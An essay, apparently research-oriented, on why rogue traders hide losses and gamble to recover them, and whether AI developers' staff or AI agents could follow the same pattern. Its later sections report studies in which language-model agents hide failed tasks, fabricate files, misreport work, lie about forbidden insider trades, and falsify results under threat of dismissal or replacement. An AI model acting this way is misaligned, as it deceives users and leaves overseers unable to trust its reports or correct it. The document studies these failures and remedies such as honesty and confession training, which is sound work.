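| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Most of these cases involved stealing or misusing an employer's money or property, and the losses seem to grow by a fairly steady amount each month rather than multiplying. Leaving out the open-ended last row, each median loss divided by the midpoint of its time range comes to between about $8,000 and $15,000 a month. By contrast, Leeson's hidden loss grew by less than £2 million a month in 1993, about £15 million a month in 1994, and about £300 million a month in early 1995.

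In ACFE's survey, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anybody found it. Even the fastest method of detection, surveillance and monitoring, took a median of six months. Under the model, a bank must find half of all losses growing at Leeson's 1994 rate within about 3.8 months, so a bank only as quick as the average employer in the survey would be much too slow.

Frauds that lasted longer cost more, partly because senior people can take more money and are better placed to hide it. In ACFE's cases, owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000 over 23 months, compared with $50,000 over 8 months for ordinary employees.

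The size of a loss can also affect how long it stays hidden. A large loss may need more elaborate concealment, which takes investigators longer to unravel, but it may also be easier to notice. In a model described on Oxford Law Blogs (2022), a regulator looks harder at a firm that has probably built up a lot of fraud, and spends little on detection when it expects to find little. If banks do the same, h rises with the size of the loss. This would stop some losses from growing indefinitely, but the bank would look least carefully while the loss was still cheap to deal with.

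The durations in ACFE's survey come only from detected frauds. Dyck et al. estimate that corporate fraud in the United States has about a one in three chance of being detected, with a range of 24 to 45 per cent, and they regard this as an upper bound. Hidden trading losses may be easier or harder to detect, but including undetected frauds would presumably make the durations longer.

### Should checks be announced?

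A trader who knows when the next check is due can prepare for it, as Kerviel did when he replaced his fictitious trades before they fell due. Surprise checks make this harder, but if the bank chooses the dates at random, it may leave a long gap between checks when a loss is growing fastest.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modeled this choice with a regulator and a firm. The firm benefits from a reputation for quality, but maintaining it takes effort that the regulator can't see. Inspections reveal the firm's current quality but cost money, and the regulator wants to keep the firm working hard at the lowest cost.

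The firm cares less about an inspection that is far away. Let s be the time until the next inspection. Let d be a rate that combines the firm's impatience with how quickly the effect of its effort wears off. The firm keeps working if, at every moment,

average of e^(−ds) ≥ b,

where b is higher when effort is more expensive. With scheduled inspections, the longest gap that satisfies this condition is ln(1/b)/d. With random ones, the regulator needs an average of d × b/(1 − b) inspections a year.

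If d is 1 and b is one half, for example, the regulator must schedule an inspection every 8.3 months, but needs only one a year on average if the dates are random, which is about 30 per cent fewer. Under a schedule, the firm has the weakest reason to work just after an inspection, so the regulator must make the gap short enough to motivate the firm even then. When inspections are random, the next one is always equally likely to be close.

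Varas and colleagues also considered a regulator that values the information from an inspection for its own sake. Scheduled inspections are more useful to such a regulator because they can take place when its knowledge is out of date. A regulator with both aims may do best by leaving a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, then inspecting at random.

Whether random or regular checks are better depends on whether they are meant to deter the trader or to find a hidden loss. Suppose a bank can afford four checks a year and the loss grows exponentially at a rate of 2.2 a year. If the checks are random, averaging four a year, a £2 million loss reaches £4.4 million on average before the bank finds it, and there is a 14 per cent chance that the bank won't check at all in the first six months. If the bank checks every three months, the loss reaches only £3.5 million by the next check,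 even if the trader hides it the day after the last one.

So a fixed schedule limits the loss better, provided that each check works. If the trader can hide the loss for a day, the schedule is useless and random checks are far better. A period without inspections is also riskier here than in the model, because at Leeson's rate a loss would triple in six months. A bank might therefore combine surprise checks with a maximum gap between them.

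Compulsory leave can be an effective check even if the trader knows the date, because hiding a loss usually takes daily work. In ACFE's cases, people who refused to take holidays caused a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 overall. Employers that used surprise audits lost roughly half as much as employers that didn't, and the frauds lasted roughly half as long, although they may also have had better managers and records.

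A bank also has to carry out the checks it plans. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, point out that an inspector who expects everybody to comply has little reason to inspect. People notice when the inspector misses a fixed date, but if the dates are random, the inspector can do fewer inspections without anyone noticing. They suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, with records that outsiders can verify.

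At Barings, the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, was worried about the sums going to Singapore, but a planned visit did not take place. In January 1995 he was still stressing the need for one, and he finally decided to go on 6 February, The Independent reported.

More checks can even make matters worse if the checks are bad. Suppose a trader thinks it equally likely that the bank's checks are useless or that each has a 50 per cent chance of finding the loss. After three checks find nothing, the trader should put the chance that they work at only 11 per cent. If a working check would find the loss 90 per cent of the time, just one check that finds nothing would lower the trader's estimate to 9 per cent. Cheynel and colleagues show that stronger detection can increase fraud in this way, because a manager learns sooner that the monitor is ineffective.

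### Does an approaching check provoke a last large bet?

Suppose a trader with £6 million to hide and a capacity of £830 million learns that auditors will arrive in a week, which leaves time for only one even bet. The chance of recovering the loss falls from above 99 per cent to 50 per cent, so confession becomes more attractive. But a trader who still prefers to gamble has to stake £6 million at once. An announced check could therefore lead some traders to confess and others to make a large bet.

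Leeson's last weeks look like an example of the second response. The Independent reported that the Singapore exchange asked Barings on 5 January 1995 about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments for account 88888, and wrote again on 11 January after getting no proper explanation. By the end of the month the auditors were asking about a missing $75 million. Over the same period Leeson was building the position that ruined the bank.

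However, the falling market gave him another reason to bet more. The Kobe earthquake struck on 17 January, and on 23 January the Nikkei fell by 1,000 points. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, he then bought futures heavily. A trader who was doubling up after losses would have bought them whether or not anyone was asking questions.

He wasn't trading more contracts than before, either. Brown and Steenbeek put the volume passing through account 88888 at 90,000 contracts in January 1995, slightly below the peak of 96,121 in September 1994. Volume is an imperfect measure of the size of his position, since a trader can buy and sell many contracts without holding many at once. But these figures don't suggest a sudden burst of trading when the questions began.

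The risk department's questions can't have prompted Kerviel to start building his €49 billion position, because he began on 2 January 2008, five days before the department noticed anything odd. They might have encouraged him to continue. Adoboli's loss had reached about its final size before the accountant William Steward began questioning him.

We can't tell from these cases whether an approaching check makes traders bet more. It would be better to compare traders who received notice of a check with similar traders who didn't, in the same market on the same days. A bank can avoid the danger by suspending a trader's access to the market before asking about a discrepancy. Barings, UBS and Société Générale all let the trader keep betting while his colleagues waited for answers.

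### Making confession worth more than another bet

Traders rarely confess until someone is close to finding them out. Only about 1 per cent of the cases in ACFE's survey were revealed by a confession, and those frauds had lasted a median of 14 months by then.

The confession inequality suggests that leniency for a small, early loss would have to be almost complete. A trader with £6 million to hide and a capacity of £830 million would confess only if confession were worth more than 99 on a scale from 0 (being caught) to 100 (full recovery). A trader who would keep the job but lose a year's bonus might still not confess. Even if the bank imposed no penalty, the trader would lose some standing among colleagues.

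Faster detection makes confession easier to encourage. Suppose it takes a month to win the money back. The trader must then recover the loss and avoid discovery for that month, so the chance of success is q × e^(−h/12). The table shows how much confession must be worth to a trader with £6 million to hide.

| Average time to detection | Capacity of £830m | Capacity of £12m |
|---|---|---|
| The bank never checks | 99 | 50 |
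| 1 year | 91 | 46 |
| 3 months | 71 | 36 |
| 1 month | 37 | 18 |

Lowering a trader's capacity helps as much as improving detection. A futures trader's capacity depends largely on cash for margin calls, which a bank can limit without knowing that a loss exists. The Singapore inspectors thought Barings should have investigated Leeson's requests for funds from June 1994. The bank sent him S$1.7 billion (about £760 million) to cover his losses.

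Leeson's requests for cash looked odd. The Independent reported that he and his staff asked for round amounts at the end of each day's trading. London calculated how much cash its clients' positions needed, and when Singapore asked for more, London seems to have assumed that the rest was for another Barings business. A rule against sending money that London couldn't match to a known position would have reduced how much Leeson could bet and exposed the problem.

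The limit can encourage a trader to confess only if the trader knows about it. One who learns of it after losing the money may have no time to reconsider. A limit on cash from head office wouldn't have stopped Iguchi. His bank would have needed someone else to check that the securities in his charge were still there.

### Evidence from amnesties

Many organisations have tried leniency for people who own up, though none of the best-known programmes dealt with hidden trading losses. Kapon's *Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (2022) gives several examples. More than 100,000 deserters returned to the Red Army under an amnesty in June 1919. Australia collected over 650,000 guns in a 1997 buy-back. The US Department of Justice offers leniency to price-fixing cartel members who report themselves, and calls this its most important tool for detecting cartels.

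These programmes had advantages that a bank may lack. Australia paid people for their guns. Cartel members can betray each other, so each has a reason to confess before somebody else does. A trader who alone knows about a loss doesn't have that reason. But other people often know something. A colleague testified that everybody on Adoboli's desk knew about his hidden profits, and Kerviel's assistant entered some of the fictitious trades. In such cases, offering leniency to the first person who comes forward might work better than offering it only to the trader.

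Tax amnesties offer a closer comparison, since people can often hide money abroad without help from anyone likely to report them. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) examines what happened when foreign countries began automatically sending Switzerland information about its residents' accounts. It reports that about seven in ten of the people who used the Swiss amnesty did so because of the exchange. For most of them, then, the offer of leniency wasn't enough until discovery became much more likely.

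A trader might also delay confessing in the hope of better terms. In Kapon's model, the best amnesty becomes more generous over time until it reaches a limit, and then starts again on harsher terms. People who gain little from their crimes report at any time, while those who gain a lot wait for the most generous terms. If a hidden loss is growing, waiting costs the bank more, so a bank would probably do better to offer its best terms at the start.

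Achim and Knoepfle reach a similar conclusion in their model, where someone may break a rule despite trying to comply. That person might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection, much as a trader hopes to win back a loss before the next audit. To prevent this, the inspector reduces the penalty for people who report early.

American pilots who unintentionally break a flying regulation can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate breaches. A similar rule at a bank would protect a trader who went over a limit by mistake and reported it, but not one who had already forged a trade to hide a loss. To encourage the second trader to confess, a bank would have to offer more protection than this.

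The trader also has to believe the promise. A bank can promise not to dismiss someone, but it can't promise that prosecutors or regulators will do nothing. The bank should choose carefully who hears the confession. After Iguchi confessed, Daiwa's senior managers hid the losses for almost two months. Someone outside the trading business, with no responsibility for the trader's results, would have less reason to hide losses.

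### Would leniency encourage the first bet?

If traders know they can confess without punishment, they may take more unauthorised risks to begin with. For example, a secret bet might have an even chance of winning or losing £1 million. The trader gets a £50,000 bonus if it wins and, under complete leniency, pays nothing if it loses. On average, the trader gains £25,000, while the bank only breaks even before paying the bonus.

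A model summarised by Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website, predicts that taxpayers who expect an amnesty will evade more tax in advance. It also predicts more evasion under governments that seem weak, even if they never offer an amnesty. Similarly, a bank known for forgiving everyone could find that more of its traders hide losses.

Faster detection gives the bank some room to punish traders who confess. In the table above, if detection takes a month on average, a trader with a capacity of £12 million will confess if confession is worth more than 18. The bank could then take away the trader's bonus or market access for a while and still leave confession the better choice. If the bank never checks and the trader's capacity is £830 million, the bank has almost no room for a penalty.

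Cheynel and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the monitor ignores frauds below some threshold and punishes larger ones with steeply rising severity. In their model, this can prevent large frauds. The approach seems better suited to a manager who decides how much to misstate than to a trader with an open position. A trader's hidden loss can be below the threshold in the morning and well above it by the afternoon because the market has moved.

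A bank can also forgive the concealment without rewarding the original bet. It could refuse to pay bonuses on profits from unauthorised trades, so the trader in the example would no longer get £50,000 for winning. The secret bet would then be worth nothing to the trader on average, even if confession carried no penalty.

For this to work, the bank has to question profits as carefully as losses. Société Générale instead gave Kerviel a bonus for results that came largely from unauthorised bets, and Adoboli's manager congratulated him on a profit he made by breaking his limit.

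## Could insiders at AI companies, or AI systems themselves, follow the same pattern?

Five conditions made the trading cases possible, and none of them requires a financial market. The table compares Leeson's case with a hypothetical one at an AI company.

| Condition | Leeson at Barings | A manager at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the insider knows of the failure | He hid his losses in account 88888 | The manager records a failed safety test as a pass |
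| Discovery would bring a heavy penalty | By the third year he expected a criminal case | The manager would lose the job and perhaps face a lawsuit |
| The insider can raise the stakes | London kept sending him cash | The manager can ask for more computing power, a faster launch or fewer reviews |
| Others bear most of the cost | Barings lost £827 million | Users and the public would suffer the harm |
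| The same person carries the failure forward | He ran both the trading and its accounts | The manager also runs the next test |

A gamble for resurrection can happen without all five conditions. In the 1980s, regulators knew that many American savings banks were insolvent, and some owners gambled anyway. But when all five conditions hold, the insider has a reason to raise the stakes and nobody else knows to stop them.

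### A failed safety test

The example of the manager is reasoning by analogy with banks, and doesn't describe anything known to have happened at an AI company.

AI developers test new systems before release, for instance to see whether a system would help someone make a weapon. Suppose a manager finds a week before launch that a system fails such a test. She expects her team to fix the flaw within a month, so she records a pass and the launch goes ahead. When the fix doesn't work, her best hope is a new version without the flaw, and she asks to take charge of both its training and its testing to get it out quickly. If the new version is sound, it replaces the old one and nobody has a reason to recheck the earlier result, but otherwise the flaw is now in a more capable system with more users.

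The confession inequality applies to her as it does to a trader, except that the chance of a successful repair replaces the recovery probability. The inequality doesn't include the number of people she puts at risk.

Her request for more authority wouldn't look suspicious. A manager who had reported the failure might ask for the same powers, and the company might sensibly grant them. But if the failure had been reported, the company would know what it was risking and could put somebody else in charge of the test.

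The analogy is weak in several places. Unlike a trader's position, a failed safety test has no daily price, so a manager who hides one may not know whether the problem is getting worse. There is also no margin call to force her to act or to expose the failure.

Often no single bet would undo the failure either. If thieves copy the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, no later success can get the copy back. A manager who hides that breach may stay silent and hope that nobody notices, but has much less reason to gamble than a trader does, because a gamble has almost no chance of undoing the loss. A failed test is more like a trading loss, since a working fix can remove the flaw, though it can't reverse harm that has already happened.

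Kerviel had to keep replacing his fictitious trades to avoid detection, whereas a false safety test result can stay on file for years without further work. Compulsory leave would therefore be less likely to expose it, and a company would do better to have someone else repeat the test. But safety tests usually involve several people and leave computer records, so one manager might struggle to keep a result secret. The pattern seems most plausible where the failure can be fixed and one person controls the evidence.

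### Language models that lose bets

Researchers have run experiments on AI systems themselves. Most of these use large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. A language model becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as access to files or a trading account, and lets it carry out a task in several steps.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. The machine paid out three times the stake 30 per cent of the time, so every dollar staked lost 10 cents on average. Each model played 1,600 games with bets fixed at $10 and 1,600 in which it could stake anything from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, between 0 and 3.1 per cent of the fixed-bet games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5 to 72 per cent of the games in which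 the model chose its own stakes.

Models that could choose their stakes raised the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58 per cent after a loss and 28 per cent after a win. The measure exaggerates this apparent loss chasing. Lee and colleagues counted every cut in the share as zero, so any model that varied its stakes would show an average rise. A loss also shrinks the balance, which raises the share even if the stake stays the same.

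Suppose a model starts with $100 and bets either $10 or $20 at random each time. By the same measure, the share of its money that it bets would rise by about 40 per cent after losing the first bet and 17 per cent after winning it, even though the result has no effect on how it chooses its stakes.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the stake was always $70, and in 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it. When it could choose again every round, up to the same $70, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent. With a fixed stake it usually stopped at its first loss, and with a free choice it played about 16 rounds. (A player who loses $70 out of $100 can't afford another $70 bet, which may account for part of the gap.)

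So the danger came partly from continuing to play, not just from doubling bets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets than when it had to bet the maximum each time, even though the bets it chose were well below that maximum on average. It lost its money through many moderate bets, more like a gambler who won't leave the table than like Leeson in his last weeks.

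In a second game, the models could choose among losing investments or leave. Asking them to set their own targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, and in nearly half of the games with this instruction, the model raised its target during play. A player can't use a target that keeps moving to decide when to stop. Leeson didn't stop either when he got back to zero in July 1993.

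All six models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Trading agents with less freedom have behaved better. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on agents that declared a maximum loss for each position when they opened it. They did not take more risk or trade more often after losing. In 23 of 24 runs, they kept to a limit of five open positions.

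*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months in which language models managed capital. The settings around the models affected their behaviour more than their own reasoning did. For example, a slider fixed how much the agents could borrow relative to their capital, regardless of market conditions. Both results are compatible with the slot-machine experiments, in which models rarely went bankrupt unless they could choose a new stake after a loss.

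### Language models with a failing investment

Escalation of commitment is harder to find in AI systems. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Staw's students had put about $13 million of $20 million into the failing division they had chosen. The model put in $4.65 million when it had made the first choice itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made it. Its response to the results was close to textbook advice.

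Barkett and colleagues then tested two copies of the model together. When the copies decided as equals, they favoured the failing division in 99.2 per cent of 251 trials, compared with 46.2 per cent of 249 trials when one was in charge and the other advised. However, the published averages are inconsistent. The paper gives 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares that the two groups gave to one of the divisions, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but it reports 0.487. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

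In the last version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the executive's stock options also depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees. He therefore had a financial reason to support the division, whatever he felt about his earlier decisions. Barkett and colleagues didn't test an executive with the same financial pressures but no past attachment to the division, so the result doesn't distinguish escalation from self-interest.

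Other tests have mostly found little escalation:

- *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no tendency in gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, to continue a project because of money already spent. Changing the wording, the subject or the character that the model played made no difference.
- *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) offered a model called Jev a doubtful investment 2,000 times, and it refused every time. Past spending still raised the probability that it gave to investing, by 5 to 9 percentage points.
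- *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which people tend to stick with a goal for too long. Two models, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, persisted about as much as people do, while others did so far more or far less.

Models were probably trained on descriptions of the classic experiments, so they may recognise the question and give the approved answer. The less familiar game, in which some models did persist, may therefore be a better guide to how they would act at work.

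### Agents that hide failed tasks

The evidence that agents hide failures is much stronger. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that an honest agent would have said it couldn't properly complete, because, for example, a tool was broken or a file didn't exist.

When agents couldn't open the file they needed, they gave an answer without mentioning the problem 62.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version and passed it off as the real one 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5 never did this, and Guo and colleagues think that is probably because OpenAI trained it against deception.

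Nobody had threatened these agents or promised them anything. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that an error message is a weak signal to stop. A model may therefore hide a failure without the fear that kept Leeson silent. Telling three of the models not to guess and to report any problem cut the rate from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

Pressure makes AI systems deceive more often. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were the same except that one added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a warning that missing a deadline could lead to replacement. Another model judged whether each agent had misrepresented what it knew. The table shows how often four of the models did so in long tasks, where new facts arrived along the way.

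| Model | Ordinary version | With pressure or temptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 58.3% | 83.3% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks under pressure, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. It found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs where its judge reached a verdict, and very little by GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. In one run it used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the ones it was meant to.

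The two studies used different tasks, definitions of deception and judges. Xu and colleagues used a model from Anthropic as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues used one from Google. A model that looks honest in one set of tasks may not be honest in another, so neither table of rates should be read as a measure of character.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to forward a return label it couldn't open. It wrote a text file, gave it the label's original name and reported that it had sent the label. This agent got a higher score for completing the task than one that admitted the problem. A developer who trained models on such scores would reward them for hiding failures, much as Kerviel's bonus rewarded his unauthorised bets.

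People who use agents at work have run into the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 679 of the failures users described, or 10.3 per cent, involved an agent misreporting what it had done. Because this is a share of reported failures, it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work.

### The trading experiment of 2023

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues put GPT-4 in a position much like a rogue trader's by having it play an investment manager at a fictional firm. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes how the model received an inside tip, traded on it, and left it out of its report to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

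In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues ran the same scenario on seven later models that anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama and Gemma. Single agents made the forbidden trade in 35.4 per cent of runs. In 31 per cent of all runs, they also hid the reason and kept up the lie when the manager asked directly. Teams of three agents made the trade in 68.2 per cent of runs and kept up the lie in 62.2 per cent.

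Working in a team mainly made the agents more likely to make the trade. Once they had made it, single agents lied to the end about 88 per cent of the time and teams about 91 per cent.

Critics have questioned whether this counts as deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that the experimenters gave the model its role and goal, so it may only have been continuing a story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also asks whether the model believed that it was deceiving anyone. The objection matters for claims about what a model intends, but less to a firm that uses a model as a trading agent, since the firm would give it the same role.

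The scenario also differs from hiding a loss because the trade made money. The model had a forbidden method to hide, but no loss to win back.

### Does hiding a failure make an AI system raise the stakes?

Nobody appears to have shown that AI systems or insiders at AI companies follow the same pattern. Some experiments have shown AI models continuing to bet after losses, and others have shown models hiding failures. A rogue trader does both, and continuing to bet may depend on hiding the losses.

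| Experiment | What went wrong | Could the model hide it? | Could it then raise the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Losing bets | No | Yes |
| Barkett and colleagues | A failing division | No | Yes, once |
| Guo and colleagues | A broken tool or missing file | Yes | No |
| Onyame and colleagues | A forbidden trade | Yes | No |

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the closest experiment. The researchers had four models each act as a company's financial manager and warned them that repeated losses would lead to dismissal. Each model had to report the results for five years, the first two profitable and the last three unprofitable. They ran the test five times per model.

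All 40 reports on the profitable years were accurate. The models reported false profits in 7 of 20 runs for the first bad year, 10 of 20 for the second and 14 of 20 for the third. They often altered the underlying data too, and three of the four models denied it when shown the evidence.

This example has a failure, a penalty and a growing deception, but no bet that could recover the money. The deception may have grown because one lie made the next easier, or because the threat of dismissal became more pressing with each bad year. Guo and colleagues call the deception in their own case studies "escalatory" because agents added further fabrications, such as analysing a report they had just invented, but those agents did not put more at risk.

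A direct test would be fairly simple. An agent would lose half of a fund, and the experimenter would decide at random whether its supervisor could see the loss. Letting the agent decide whether to hide the loss would spoil the comparison, because models that hide losses might also be more willing to gamble. The experimenter would also vary the penalty for discovery, then offer every agent the same series of fair bets. If agents bet more when the loss was hidden, and especially when the penalty was severe, concealment would be causing them to take more risk. The experiment would need about 385 runs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share of agents that gamble. Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials in total.

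### Resets and copies

A trader remembers yesterday's loss, but a language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless someone saves notes or a record for it to read. Whether an AI system meets the fifth condition, that the same actor carries the failure forward, therefore depends on how people set it up.

Within one conversation, a model's past answers affect its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traced this effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity. Blocking that direction removed at least 86 per cent of the effect and did little harm to most models' general ability. A simpler remedy is to give the decision to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier answers, as a bank might give a losing position to another trader. But if the first copy has falsified the record, the new one will rely on the false figures.

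Longer tasks may also give models more chances to hide failures. *LH-Deception* (2025) found more deception by models that needed more rounds to finish their work, but those models may have been worse at the task and so had more failures to hide.

A second copy of an AI system has the same training and may have the same weaknesses, so it can't act as an independent supervisor. In tests by Onyame and colleagues, teams of several agents behaved worse than single agents. Copies also multiply small risks. In the earlier example, a trader hiding £6 million had a 1 in 138 chance of ruin. If 1,000 copies of an AI system each took that risk with separate bets, about seven would fail, and the chance that none did would be below 1 in 1,000. If they all made the same bets, they would probably all succeed, but there would be a 1 in 138 chance that they all failed.

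### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Developers can adjust a model's response to losses in a way that banks can't adjust a trader's. In two small models, Lee and colleagues compared internal activity during bold and cautious bets. Adding the difference to the models' activity raised their stakes, and removing it lowered them by about 4 to 5 per cent of the balance. Telling a model to maximise its expected winnings also helped, narrowing the gap in bankruptcies between games where it chose its stakes and games where they were fixed.

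*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) claims that training based on gambling research can reduce such risk-taking without making models less capable. But *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that a simple description of an agent's personality was enough to shift how much risk it took, so someone could make an agent reckless by accident.

A model that maximised its user's expected wealth would refuse a bet that loses money on average. But a model that cared only about avoiding replacement could calculate the odds just as carefully and still take the bet to try to recover a hidden loss, because a small loss would get it replaced as surely as a large one. Making the model more cautious about money wouldn't remove this incentive to "gamble for resurrection". Its developer would have to change what the model counts as a loss, or what happens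 when it admits a hidden loss.

### Training models to confess

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a way to let models confess without being punished for it. After a model answers a question, they ask it to report separately whether it followed its instructions. During training, the model is rewarded for the honesty of this report, and nothing in the report, including an admission of cheating, affects its reward for the original answer.

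Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had broken its instructions. It often did so, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method works only if admitting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a convincing denial. It also leaves the reward for cheating in place, so it can reveal faults without discouraging new ones, like a bank that forgives a trader for hiding a bet but still pays a bonus on the winnings.

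Onyame and colleagues tried a different kind of honesty training, using general examples that did not involve insider trading. Some of the examples taught models to acknowledge earlier dishonesty. In teams, the share of runs with a forbidden trade fell from 68 to 37 per cent, and the share of runs in which agents kept lying about the trade under direct questioning fell from 62 to 30 per cent. Most of the improvement came from agents not making the trade in the first place. Among the teams that still made it, about 81 per cent lied to the end, compared with 91 per cent before.

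They then had a small, honest model guide the larger ones word by word as they wrote. They tested this with 20 combinations of instructions and pressure. In the one where the instructions stressed ethics but the scenario threatened the firm's survival, the guidance cut the share of team runs with a persistent lie from 80 to 3 per cent.

An agent may also need permission to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 risky situations and found that telling them they could quit made them substantially safer. This resembles a bank letting a trader close a losing position without justifying it. Such permission can work before the agent or trader has anything to confess.

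Models can also confess too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when they are falsely accused of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the blame and damaged correct work in 35 per cent of runs. In one case, a message claimed that a published summary contained secrets, although the agent could read a record showing that the security team had approved it. A company that rewards confessions would therefore have to check them against the record of what the agent did, as a bank would check a trader's account of a loss.
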